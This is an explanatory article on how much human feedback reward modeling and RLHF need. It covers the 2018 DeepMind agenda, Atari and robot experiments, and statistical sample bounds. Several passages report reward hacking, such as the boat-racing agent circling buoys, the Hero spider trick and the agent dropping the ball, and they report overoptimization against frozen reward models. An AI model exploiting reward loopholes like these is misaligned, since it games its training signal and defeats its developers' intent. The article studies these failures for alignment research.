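# Was human feedback too scarce for reward modeling? The 2018 concern and what happened in practice

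## What the 2018 agenda said about the amount of feedback

Reward modeling is a method for training an AI system toward a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system then trains to earn a high score from that model. Developers of language models use a version of the method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researcher Jan Leike said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that they show a person several samples and ask which one the person prefers.

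Reward modeling may need a great many human judgements, which take time and money to collect. In November 2018, it was unclear how many it would need and whether anyone could afford them. That month, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, set out a research agenda for the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Much of the evidence available to them came from video games and simulated robots. The agenda named five challenges, any one of which might stop reward modeling from reaching harder tasks. The first was "amount of feedback". The other four were feedback that covers the wrong situations, agents that exploit loopholes in the reward, outcomes too harmful to allow even once, and agents that fail to pursue a correct reward well.

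### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward. (By extension, "policy" also means the model or agent being trained.) An Atari game has a score that can serve as the reward, but tasks like answering email or running a business have no such score, and a hand-written substitute can go wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike recalled an agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game. The game gave points for passing over buoys, so instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing.

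A person could in principle watch the agent and supply every reward by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and said the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. They instead asked a person about a small sample of the behaviour and let a model score the rest, an approach the 2018 agenda built on. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and trains on the scores it receives from the reward model. Software picks pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who says which clip is better. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.

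The usual unit of feedback is one comparison. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning. People can also give feedback on tasks they cannot do themselves. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell from a video whether an agent has done one. Training by imitation needs someone who can perform the task, and Leike and colleagues noted that these demonstrations might cost much more than feedback, though they did not know whether imitation would need more or less data.

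To turn comparisons into rewards, a formula has to connect the two. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the total reward that the reward model assigns to clips A and B. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired contests, gives the probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

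Chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training makes these predicted probabilities fit the recorded answers, by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the set of comparisons $D$:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{D} \left[ \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \right]$$

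Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the person chose A, and the values are swapped if the person chose B. Both are one half for a tie. Christiano and colleagues dropped a pair if the person could not compare the clips.

Suppose the reward model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, in which case training will shrink the gap or reverse it. If 100 people judge the same pair and 73 of them choose A, the gap that fits their answers best is again about 1, so the method estimates the strength of a preference from how often people disagree about it.

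The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so comparisons leave the absolute level of the reward undetermined. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread. The formula's assumption about mistakes is more troublesome. It implies that a person almost never picks the worse clip once the gap in reward is large, whereas real people make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. With a gap of 10, a single mistake would add about 10 to the loss and pull the model a long way toward a wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so the same mistake adds only about 3. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses the same Bradley–Terry assumption and cautions that unmodelled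 irrationality or bias in the teacher could lead to poor inferences about preferences.

### "Within a realistic budget"

In the 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues argued that, in principle, a model with enough capacity can learn the correct reward function if it has unlimited data from the right distribution, meaning the situations that matter for the task. Even a lookup table that stored one reward for each situation would work. They asked whether the reward model could become accurate enough on an amount of data that people can produce or label "within a realistic budget". They thought this depended on how well the model generalizes, because each label is more useful if the model can extend what it has learned to situations nobody has labelled.

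In a toy example, 20 yes-or-no features describe every situation an agent can meet. There are then 1,048,576 possible situations, and a lookup table needs an entry for each. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a model designed for such sums has only 20 weights to learn. The number of judgements needed to learn the same goal could therefore differ by several orders of magnitude between the two. In 2018 nobody knew where reward models for realistic tasks would fall between these extremes.

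Leike and colleagues offered two opposing conjectures about how much feedback would be needed. The hopeful one was that an agent already effective at a broad range of real-world tasks may have had to learn high-level concepts close to what its user cares about, such as cooperation, fairness and theory of mind (the grasp of what other people believe and want). Feedback would then only have to point the agent to a concept it already has, which could take far less effort than teaching the concept from scratch. In the toy case, one existing feature would already represent "fair", and the labels would only need to settle how much weight it gets. The conjecture depends on the agent learning such concepts before it receives the feedback. The game-playing agents of 2018 could not provide a test of this, but pretrained language models later did.

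The other conjecture is that more labels may not be enough. Any learner has inductive biases, tendencies that determine which rule it adopts when many fit the data. An agent that does not share human biases may fit every label and still behave in surprising or undesirable ways elsewhere. The agenda cites adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that a person would not notice but that make a neural network give a wrong answer. If reward models have the same weakness, developers may need to give them the right inductive bias as well as plenty of data, and a bigger labelling budget would help less than expected. Both conjectures could be true, since a model might have a good concept of fairness on ordinary inputs and still extend it badly to inputs unlike its training data.

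Leike and colleagues did not define a realistic budget, but they explained why cost mattered. They wanted aligned agents, which act as their users intend, to cost no more and perform no worse than agents trained by other methods, because any disadvantage would give developers a reason to build unaligned ones. By that standard, a sum that a laboratory can raise once for a demonstration may still be too much if rivals can avoid spending it. Leike and colleagues also considered only one agent and one user. They did not address whose preferences an agent should follow, although they acknowledged that the answer might change how much feedback it needs.

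### What a judgement costs

The labour cost of feedback is a product of three quantities:

**cost = number of judgements × time per judgement × hourly wage**

The cost of human feedback is the number of judgements multiplied by the time each one takes and the hourly pay. Generalization affects the number of judgements, while the time depends mainly on the difficulty of the task and the pay on the expertise it requires. This calculation leaves out recruitment, training and software. If several people judge the same pair, each answer counts as a separate judgement.

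Leike and colleagues priced feedback only once, in a footnote about annotating films. They started from an estimate that all the films in the Internet Movie Database longer than 40 minutes run to about 500,000 hours in total. They assumed a tenfold overhead, so that one hour of film takes ten hours of work, and a wage of $10 an hour:

500,000 hours of film × 10 hours of work per hour of film × $10 = $50 million

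At $10 an hour, $50 million pays for five million hours of labour, or about 2,500 people working full time for a year. This is the price of annotating one very large stock of existing material. The footnote doesn't claim that a reward model would need all of it or that this much would be enough, and it doesn't say whether $50 million is affordable. The wage is also a strong assumption, since $10 an hour rules out specialists. At $50 an hour, the same work would cost $250 million.

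Comparisons of short clips are at the other end of the scale. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues watched clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer on average. At four seconds and the footnote's wage, a comparison costs about 1.1 cents, a thousand cost $11, and $50 million would buy about 4.5 billion. The agenda also uses the example of training an agent to write fantasy novels. If a reader needs ten hours per novel and has to read two to compare them, one comparison costs $200 at the same wage. A thousand cost $200,000, about 18,000 times as much as a thousand clip comparisons.

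### Six remedies and a warning

An overview table in the agenda pairs each challenge with approaches that might ease it. For the amount of feedback there are six.

- *Online feedback.* The person goes on judging while the agent trains, so the labels follow the agent into new situations and correct the reward model where the agent has found a loophole. Leike gave the Future of Life Institute an example from the Atari game Hero, where an agent earned reward by firing close to a spider and turning the shot away at the last moment.
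- *Existing data.* Video and prose already contain a great deal about what people want, but most of it lacks annotations that could serve as reward labels. Developers could pretrain on it without labels, or pay people to annotate it, which is where the film estimate comes in.
- *Hierarchical feedback.* People judge details and larger structure separately. For the novel, low-level feedback would cover spelling, fluency and tone, while high-level feedback would deal with plot and character, which nobody can assess one paragraph at a time.
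- *Natural language.* Users state goals and corrections in words. Leike and colleagues thought this could make feedback much more efficient if a model learned to translate free text into the rigid format that reward models train on. They also hoped that models which represent goals in language would generalize better.
- *Uncertainty estimates.* If a reward model gives a usable measure of its own doubt, developers can send people only the most informative cases. This is query selection, and Christiano and colleagues had already tried a crude form of it, with mixed results.
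- *Inductive bias.* Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure that extend the labels in a sensible direction. Convolutional networks, which treat a pattern alike wherever it appears in an image, far outperform plainer networks at vision for this reason. Many modern networks, by contrast, extrapolate in straight lines, so their estimated reward can run off toward infinity on extreme inputs.

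Existing data and hierarchical feedback address only the amount of feedback, while the other four remedies also address other challenges in the table. Online feedback does not simply save money, because it requires a person throughout training. Leike and colleagues expected this to become prohibitively expensive unless the agent helped decide when it needed a judgement. The fifth remedy on the list therefore matters more to online feedback than the second does.

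Most of these remedies would reduce the number of judgements needed. For tasks like the novel, where each judgement takes a long time, the agenda separately proposes recursive reward modeling. Developers first train assistants on narrower jobs, such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar, and a person then uses the assistants' output to judge the novel. This might, for example, cut the reading for each comparison from twenty hours to one. But the assistants also learn from human feedback, and their mistakes could carry over into the training of the agent they help to judge. Leike told the Future of Life Institute a year later that his team had not yet done much work on how such errors add up.

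Leike and colleagues expected that adversarial training might make the shortage worse. In adversarial training, developers deliberately search for inputs that fool a model and then train the model on them. Applied to reward modeling, this could mean training agents to find weaknesses in the reward model, after which a person reviews each failure and adds it to the feedback data. The method was the most effective defence then known against adversarial inputs to neural networks. But every failure needs a human judgement, and Leike and colleagues warned that the method might push the data requirements "beyond affordable limits" even if it worked. The number of judgements needed thus depends on how strongly the policy will optimize against the reward model. A reward model that must withstand an agent searching for its errors could need far more than one that only has to rank ordinary behaviour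 well.

### An open question

Leike and colleagues did not forecast that human feedback would run out. They called the severity of all five challenges, and whether anyone could overcome them, an "open research question". They described the remedies as directions to explore and said that success was not guaranteed, but still saw "substantial reason for optimism". They gave no figure for sufficient accuracy, no number of comparisons, no budget ceiling and no date, so later evidence about how much feedback particular systems needed and what it cost cannot show that they missed a numerical forecast.

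The question was still open in December 2019, when Leike told the Future of Life Institute that research on the recursive scheme depended on two questions, one of which was how well reward modeling works without recursion. He also said he would have liked a theoretical bound on how much training data a network of a given size needs. No such bound existed for the deep networks in use, so developers had to find out by experiment how many judgements they needed.

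## Experiments in games and simulated robots

By the time the agenda appeared, two sets of experiments had measured how much feedback reward modeling needs, and Leike was an author of both. Both sets used tasks that already had a score. The researchers hid the score from the agent, trained it on comparisons (and, in the second set, demonstrations), and then used the score to check how well it had done.

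### Hundreds of labels for robots, thousands for Atari

Christiano and colleagues used eight robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and seven Atari games with the score blacked out. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. For the Atari games, the instructions were to play for five minutes first. At a few seconds per answer, a task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

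As a control, the researchers replaced the contractors with a synthetic oracle, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. The oracle costs almost nothing to run, so they could average its results over three to five runs per task. The results with human labels come from a single run of each task.

With 700 labels, the simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels they slightly outperformed them, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels were generally 50 to 100% as useful as synthetic ones, depending on the task. The exception was a walking task called Ant, where human labels were more useful, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

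The Atari results were mixed. On Pong and BeamRider, training on just 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched training on the true score, but on Space Invaders and Breakout it never did, even with more labels. The contractors' 5,500 labels per game often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on the contractors' labels didn't get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, however, human labels beat the same kind of training on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points, but the contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

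The method also taught behaviour for which no reward function existed. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so contractors might have needed more.

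In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of one Atari run. Renting a machine for a day cost about $25, and providing about 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because computing already cost nearly as much as labelling, they concluded that further reductions in labels were bringing diminishing returns. Halving the number of labels would cut the total from $61 to $43. Using a tenth as many would cut it to about $29, and eliminating the remaining labelling cost would save less than $4 more.

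### Seconds and minutes

A year later, the agenda still asked whether developers could afford enough feedback. The game results do not contradict that worry, because the agenda was concerned with tasks that take far longer to judge, such as writing a novel. Suppose a task needs the same 5,500 judgements as an Atari game, but each one takes ten minutes, about long enough to compare two short reports:

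5,500 judgements × 4 seconds = 22,000 seconds, or about 6 hours

5,500 judgements × 10 minutes = 55,000 minutes, or about 917 hours

At the wage given in the footnote, the labour cost rises from about $44 to about $6,600. If computing still cost $25, halving the number of labels would save $3,300, so efforts to reduce labelling would not yet have reached diminishing returns. These figures assume the same number of judgements, but a harder task might need more or fewer.

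Slow judgements also delay training. One person working 40 hours a week would need 23 weeks to supply the 917 hours, while an Atari agent trains in about a day. Collecting all the labels before training does not avoid the delay, because those labels cover only what the untrained agent does. When Christiano and colleagues tried this on Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. A developer would have to hire many judges at once or pause training until the labels arrived.

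### Demonstrations and better questions

Each comparison also gives the reward model very little information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, called preferences an inefficient way to get information from people, "providing only a few hundred bits per hour". A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and less if the answer is easy to predict. At their labelling rate of 750 comparisons an hour, comparisons could therefore supply at most 750 bits an hour. By contrast, a person playing the game can show the agent thousands of actions in a few minutes.

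Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games. The agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward model learned from the comparisons. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, which would take about nine hours to collect at their labeling rate. The first 500 came before the main training began, and the rest came during it at a falling rate. They also ran schedules with 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. In most runs, a synthetic oracle provided the labels.

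Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but the benefit varied widely between games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it finds any reward, agents without demonstrations made no progress on any of the schedules. They rarely reached situations worth comparing, so extra labels didn't help. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest labels beat an agent with all 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Enduro, where the expert had played relatively poorly, demonstrations made the agent worse.

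The recordings could also produce labels without anyone judging a clip. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips from the agent's early attempts with clips from the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better. On the full schedule this added 1,000 labels to the 500 that the synthetic oracle gave at the start. The extra labels helped in the three games that require the most exploration and hurt in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy.

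Several other attempts to reduce the number of labels needed achieved little. Ibarz and colleagues gave the reward model parts of a network pretrained to recognise objects in small photographs. This early test of the agenda's proposal to use existing data reduced the labels needed only slightly, and only in a few games.

Query selection was also disappointing. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels collected so far. The software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would label, used each model to predict the preferred clip in each pair, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, a pair would go to a person if the models gave clip A probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but probably not if all three gave 0.8, since the person's answer seemed likely to add little.

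On some tasks, choosing pairs by how much the models disagreed worked worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues said that software should ideally rank questions by the expected value of the information in the answer. Disagreement doesn't always reflect that value, because three models may disagree when a pair is nearly a tie or shows a situation that hardly matters for the game. Ibarz and colleagues also found that the method did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it.

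Some failures were not caused by a shortage of labels. In Pong and Breakout, annotators preferred clips in which the agent hit the ball to clips in which it scored. The agent then sometimes learned to drop the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. More labels from the same people would have reinforced the same mistake.

People also had to keep giving feedback for as long as the agent was learning. Ibarz and colleagues froze the final reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. This is overoptimization, in which an agent is trained so hard against a reward model that the model's score rises while true quality falls. Such failures did not persist when people kept labelling during training.

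### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models, which train on large collections of images and text, have since reduced how much labelling a new robot task needs. A robot can now improve at some simple tasks, such as picking up a toy or opening a drawer, without any human labels for those tasks, though it may not learn as well as it would from a person's judgements.

The closest successor to the 2017 experiments still compares pairs of clips and fits a Bradley–Terry model, but a vision-language model now labels most of the pairs. On simulated robot-arm tasks, *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) achieved similar or better results than earlier methods while cutting the number of human labels by up to half. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a cheaper version.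 A small model scores how closely each frame matches a written goal, such as "open the door", and labels the clip with the higher total as better. The software compares this label with the reward model's own prediction, keeping the label if the two are close and reversing it if they differ strongly. Pairs in between may go to an oracle, which can be a person or a larger vision-language model.

This method matched or beat PEBBLE, an earlier method that relies on the oracle for all its labels, with 50–80% fewer questions to the oracle. Reusing the adapted small model on related tasks raised the total saving to 75–90%. Query selection seems to do better here than it did in Atari, but the method also adds labels that don't come from the oracle and adapts the small model to the task, so the saving can't be attributed to selection alone. The saving is also in oracle questions, and is not a measured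 saving in human hours.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 45,000 scored robot episodes. They then used one of these models, without any task-specific labels, to train a real robot arm on two tasks the model had not seen. For comparison, they also trained the arm on a person's judgements and on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robots. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

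| Source of the reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person's rewards still worked best, although on the drawer task the difference was only two successes in 20 trials. The person also gave few labels. Training lasted 6,000 steps and no episode was longer than 70 steps, so the person made at least 86 yes-or-no judgements per task. Someone teaching a robot just one such task might well prefer to make those judgements themselves. A reusable reward model is more useful when there are hundreds of tasks or when nobody can watch the robot.

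Lee and colleagues still relied on human work for their training data. People had demonstrated many of the tasks, and others had scored robots' attempts at new ones. But successful demonstrations greatly outnumbered failures, so the researchers used language models to create more failures. For example, they took a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot and paired it with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale.

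*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. Software made the comparisons, much as it had with the expert recordings in Ibarz and colleagues' work. It ranked successful demonstrations above failed attempts, videos of the requested task above videos of another task, and normal videos above copies that ran partly backwards. The resulting reward model raised a real robot's success on a new task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% using the RoboReward model. A person only had to reset the scene between attempts.

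Pretraining appears to be much more useful here than it was in Atari. Liang and colleagues tested how well their pretrained vision-language model ranked failed, partial and successful attempts. When they replaced it with a different network, the rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.01, where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relation. The replacement was also much smaller, so pretraining may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result fits the agenda's hopeful conjecture that less feedback is needed when a model already has the relevant concepts.

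*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also used no robot training data. Its method prompts an existing vision-language model to describe a video without seeing the instruction. Then, in a separate call, the model writes down what success would look like and scores the description against it. The method matched or beat reward models trained on robot data, and worked best with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Simpler prompts were unreliable. When GPT-5.3 was shown a video of a robot folding a shirt and told that the robot was unfolding it, it wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames.

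People still help in ways that label counts don't include. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model that can adapt to a new task from one example, but training still uses human demonstrations, and a person guides some of the robot's exploration. Lee and colleagues also had a person check every example in their test set, since a test scored only by models could share the models' errors.

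*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of the new reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones or filter out bad ones. However, their scores for individual moments tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than what the robot had achieved, and none of the models' outputs indicated when the camera had missed the decisive view. The paper also cites an experiment in which training against a fixed reward model increased both the robot's successes and the number of times it handled the wrong object. Training is riskier than selecting among finished attempts because a policy in training can exploit any error that raises its score, while selection only requires ranking the attempts correctly.

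## What statistical theory says about how many comparisons are needed

The game and robot experiments used from a few hundred to several thousand labels per task, but those counts do not show how many a different task would need. Statisticians have worked out, under simplifying assumptions, how the number of labels needed changes with the complexity of the reward. That number depends heavily on what the reward model can already represent before labeling starts.

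At one extreme, each of *d* items has its own quality score, unrelated to the others, and the software must estimate all *d* scores from comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) showed that the error then depends on which pairs people compare. If judges compare novels only with novels and reports only with reports, even a million comparisons would not show whether the best report is better than the best novel.

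A pretrained model does connect outputs, because it describes each one with the same set of features, which are numbers that the network computes from the text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Developers remove the final layer of a pretrained language model and add a new one that turns the features into a single score. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum:

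$$r(x,y) = \theta_1\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, the $\phi$s are the features and the $\theta$s are their weights. The comparisons only have to estimate *d* weights, and each comparison of two novels also provides evidence about other texts with similar features.

### The square-root rule

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved how accurate such a reward model becomes after $n$ comparisons. Write $\theta^*$ for the true weights and $\hat\theta$ for the fitted ones. If the comparisons pin down every weight that matters, then with probability at least $1-\delta$:

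$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

The left side is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs people compared. On the right, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards can be. With both fixed, the error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping it the same with twice as many features takes about twice as many.

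The result requires the true reward to be exactly a weighted sum of known, fixed features. People's answers must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the features and weights must stay within known limits.

The table applies the rule to the earlier toy example, which describes every situation with 20 yes-or-no features, and to LLaMA 7B, a language model with 4,096 features. The table leaves out the constants, so the ratios between rows are informative but the counts are not forecasts.

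| What the comparisons must settle | *d* | Comparisons for √(*d*/*n*) = 0.1 | Comparisons for √(*d*/*n*) = 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights on 20 features | 20 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Weights on LLaMA 7B's features | 4,096 | 409,600 | 1,638,400 |
| A separate reward for each of the toy example's situations | 1,048,576 | about 105 million | about 419 million |

The constants can matter as much as *d*. Zhu and colleagues define $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB})$, where $L$ limits the size of the features and $B$ limits the size of the weights. If $LB$ rises from 1 to 5, the bound requires about 870 times as many comparisons. This is because when one output is much better than the other, the answer is easy to predict and gives little information about the exact gap.

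*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* by Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) includes a bound for feedback that people give while the policy trains. The average shortfall again shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, but the bound contains the factor $\exp(2r_{\max} + r_{\max}/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the reward weights and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 163,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real system may need far fewer comparisons than they imply.

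### Pretrained features as a smaller *d*

Even after pretraining, *d* is large. According to Liu and colleagues, the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 features and GPT-3 has 12,288. Taken at face value, the square-root rule implies that GPT-3 needs 16 times as many comparisons. But if the agenda's hopeful conjecture holds and a few of those features already capture what people care about, most of the other weights can stay near zero.

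*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) shows that when only *k* of the *d* features matter, and under an extra condition on the data, the number of comparisons needed grows with *k* log *d* instead of *d*. If 20 of 4,096 features matter, *k* log *d* is about 166, or about 1/25 of 4,096. Nobody has to know in advance which 20 they are, but the fitting method must favour solutions with few nonzero weights.

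Outside that case, describing good pretrained features as a smaller *d* is an analogy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that meaningful prompts and responses usually occupy only a small part of the feature space, which could have a similar effect. But developers often train the whole network on the comparisons, so the features change along with the weights, and Zhu and colleagues leave open what happens then. If the features miss something people care about, no choice of weights can represent the true reward, and more labels won't remove the error.

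### Accurate on the labels, wrong for the policy

A reward model can predict the labelled comparisons well and still lead to a bad policy, because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring outputs, including ones unlike any that people compared. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with only four possible actions. In it, choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains.

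A more cautious method lowers the scores of actions that the data cover poorly. In the same example, its loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The method's general guarantee also includes a coverage factor, which is large when the comparisons provide little information about the outputs that the best policy would produce. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate in the worst case. Their analysis also suggests choosing new pairs to compare whose features differ in ways that earlier comparisons have hardly covered.

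Counting pairs overstates how much information a ranking provides. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, but if a judge ranks A above B and B above C, the order of A and C is already settled. A full ranking of nine contains at most 18.5 bits of information, compared with 36 for 36 independent answers. Accordingly, the guarantee Zhu and colleagues give for rankings split into pairs improves with the number of rankings, not the number of pairs.

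### Three kilobytes of preferences

A rough calculation shows how little information a whole dataset of comparisons contains. Early experiments with language models used some 65,000 comparisons and found agreement rates of about 73%. Suppose two judges make independent mistakes and each picks the better output with probability $q$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73, \quad \text{so } q \approx 0.84$$

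If each output is equally likely to be the better one before anyone answers, one label carries this much information about which is better:

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

A comparison label would carry one bit of information if the judge were always right, and none if the judge chose at random. At 0.36 bits each, 65,000 labels carry about 23,500 bits, or about 3 kilobytes.

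Picking one concept out of a million takes 20 bits, so 23,500 bits would cover more than 1,000 such choices. That is a lot of information for choosing among concepts a model already has. It is very little for building those concepts, since a model with seven billion parameters would get one bit for every 300,000 of them. Such a dataset can help show a model which of its existing ideas of a good summary people mean, but it cannot teach language or human values from scratch.

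This estimate is too high if the judges share a bias, because their agreement then overstates how often they are right, or if some labels repeat what others already imply. Accuracy probably varies between pairs, which would raise the total. For example, if judges always got 46% of the pairs right and guessed on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time, but the total would be 3.7 kilobytes. Even perfect labels could not supply more than about 8 kilobytes. The calculation counts only the judgements, and a model may also learn something from the text of the outputs.

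*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reached figures of a similar size with a different method. It estimated the length of the shortest program that makes a pretrained model perform well at mathematical reasoning, translation or following instructions, and found that a few kilobytes could be enough. However, models that had only been pretrained often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach strong performance, and further training cut this to less than a kilobyte. Even if a short program exists, 3 kilobytes of noisy preferences might not be enough to find it.

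### More labels, slightly harder optimization

The 2018 agenda warned that a reward model might need far more feedback to withstand a policy that searches for its errors. To study this, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. They commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

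The divergence is zero if the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely produced. RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Researchers can also cap the average divergence at a budget, *K*. If a system samples *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the conventional estimate of its divergence from the starting policy is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 0.19 for two responses, 3.6 for 100 and 8.0 for 8,192.

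Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain from *M* comparisons within a budget *K*. If $\Delta$ is the expected gain over the starting policy, then:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If *K* is smaller, the policy could gain more by moving further from its starting point. If the label term is smaller, a larger budget cannot raise the limit, and the policy risks overoptimization.

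The label term comes from a counting argument. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* suit a given prompt. In this model, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the comparisons yields only the average reward. The policy's reward is therefore at most the best of about 2*pM* random draws from a bell curve, which rises very slowly as the number of draws grows.

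The next table uses $p = 0.01$ and measures the gain in units of $\sigma$.

| Comparisons | Value of *K* beyond which labels set the limit | Largest possible gain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 million | 12.2 | 4.9 |

More labels therefore allow harder optimization, but each tenfold increase in labels adds only about 2.3 to the useful budget. Raising that budget from 8 to 16 would increase the minimum number of comparisons from about 149,000 to 444 million, while the largest possible gain would rise from 4 to 5.7. This supports the warning in the agenda that strong optimization could make feedback too expensive.

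Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable set of comparisons, if large enough, can come within a constant factor of the limit. Label noise affects that factor but not the upper limit. They advise developers to increase *K* in line with log(*pM*).

The theorem assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve and that each response's reward is independent of every other's. It also assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs to compare, which excludes online feedback and most query selection. Independence is the most restrictive assumption because it rules out the generalization that the agenda relied on. Learning that one polite answer is good would not help predict the next one's reward.

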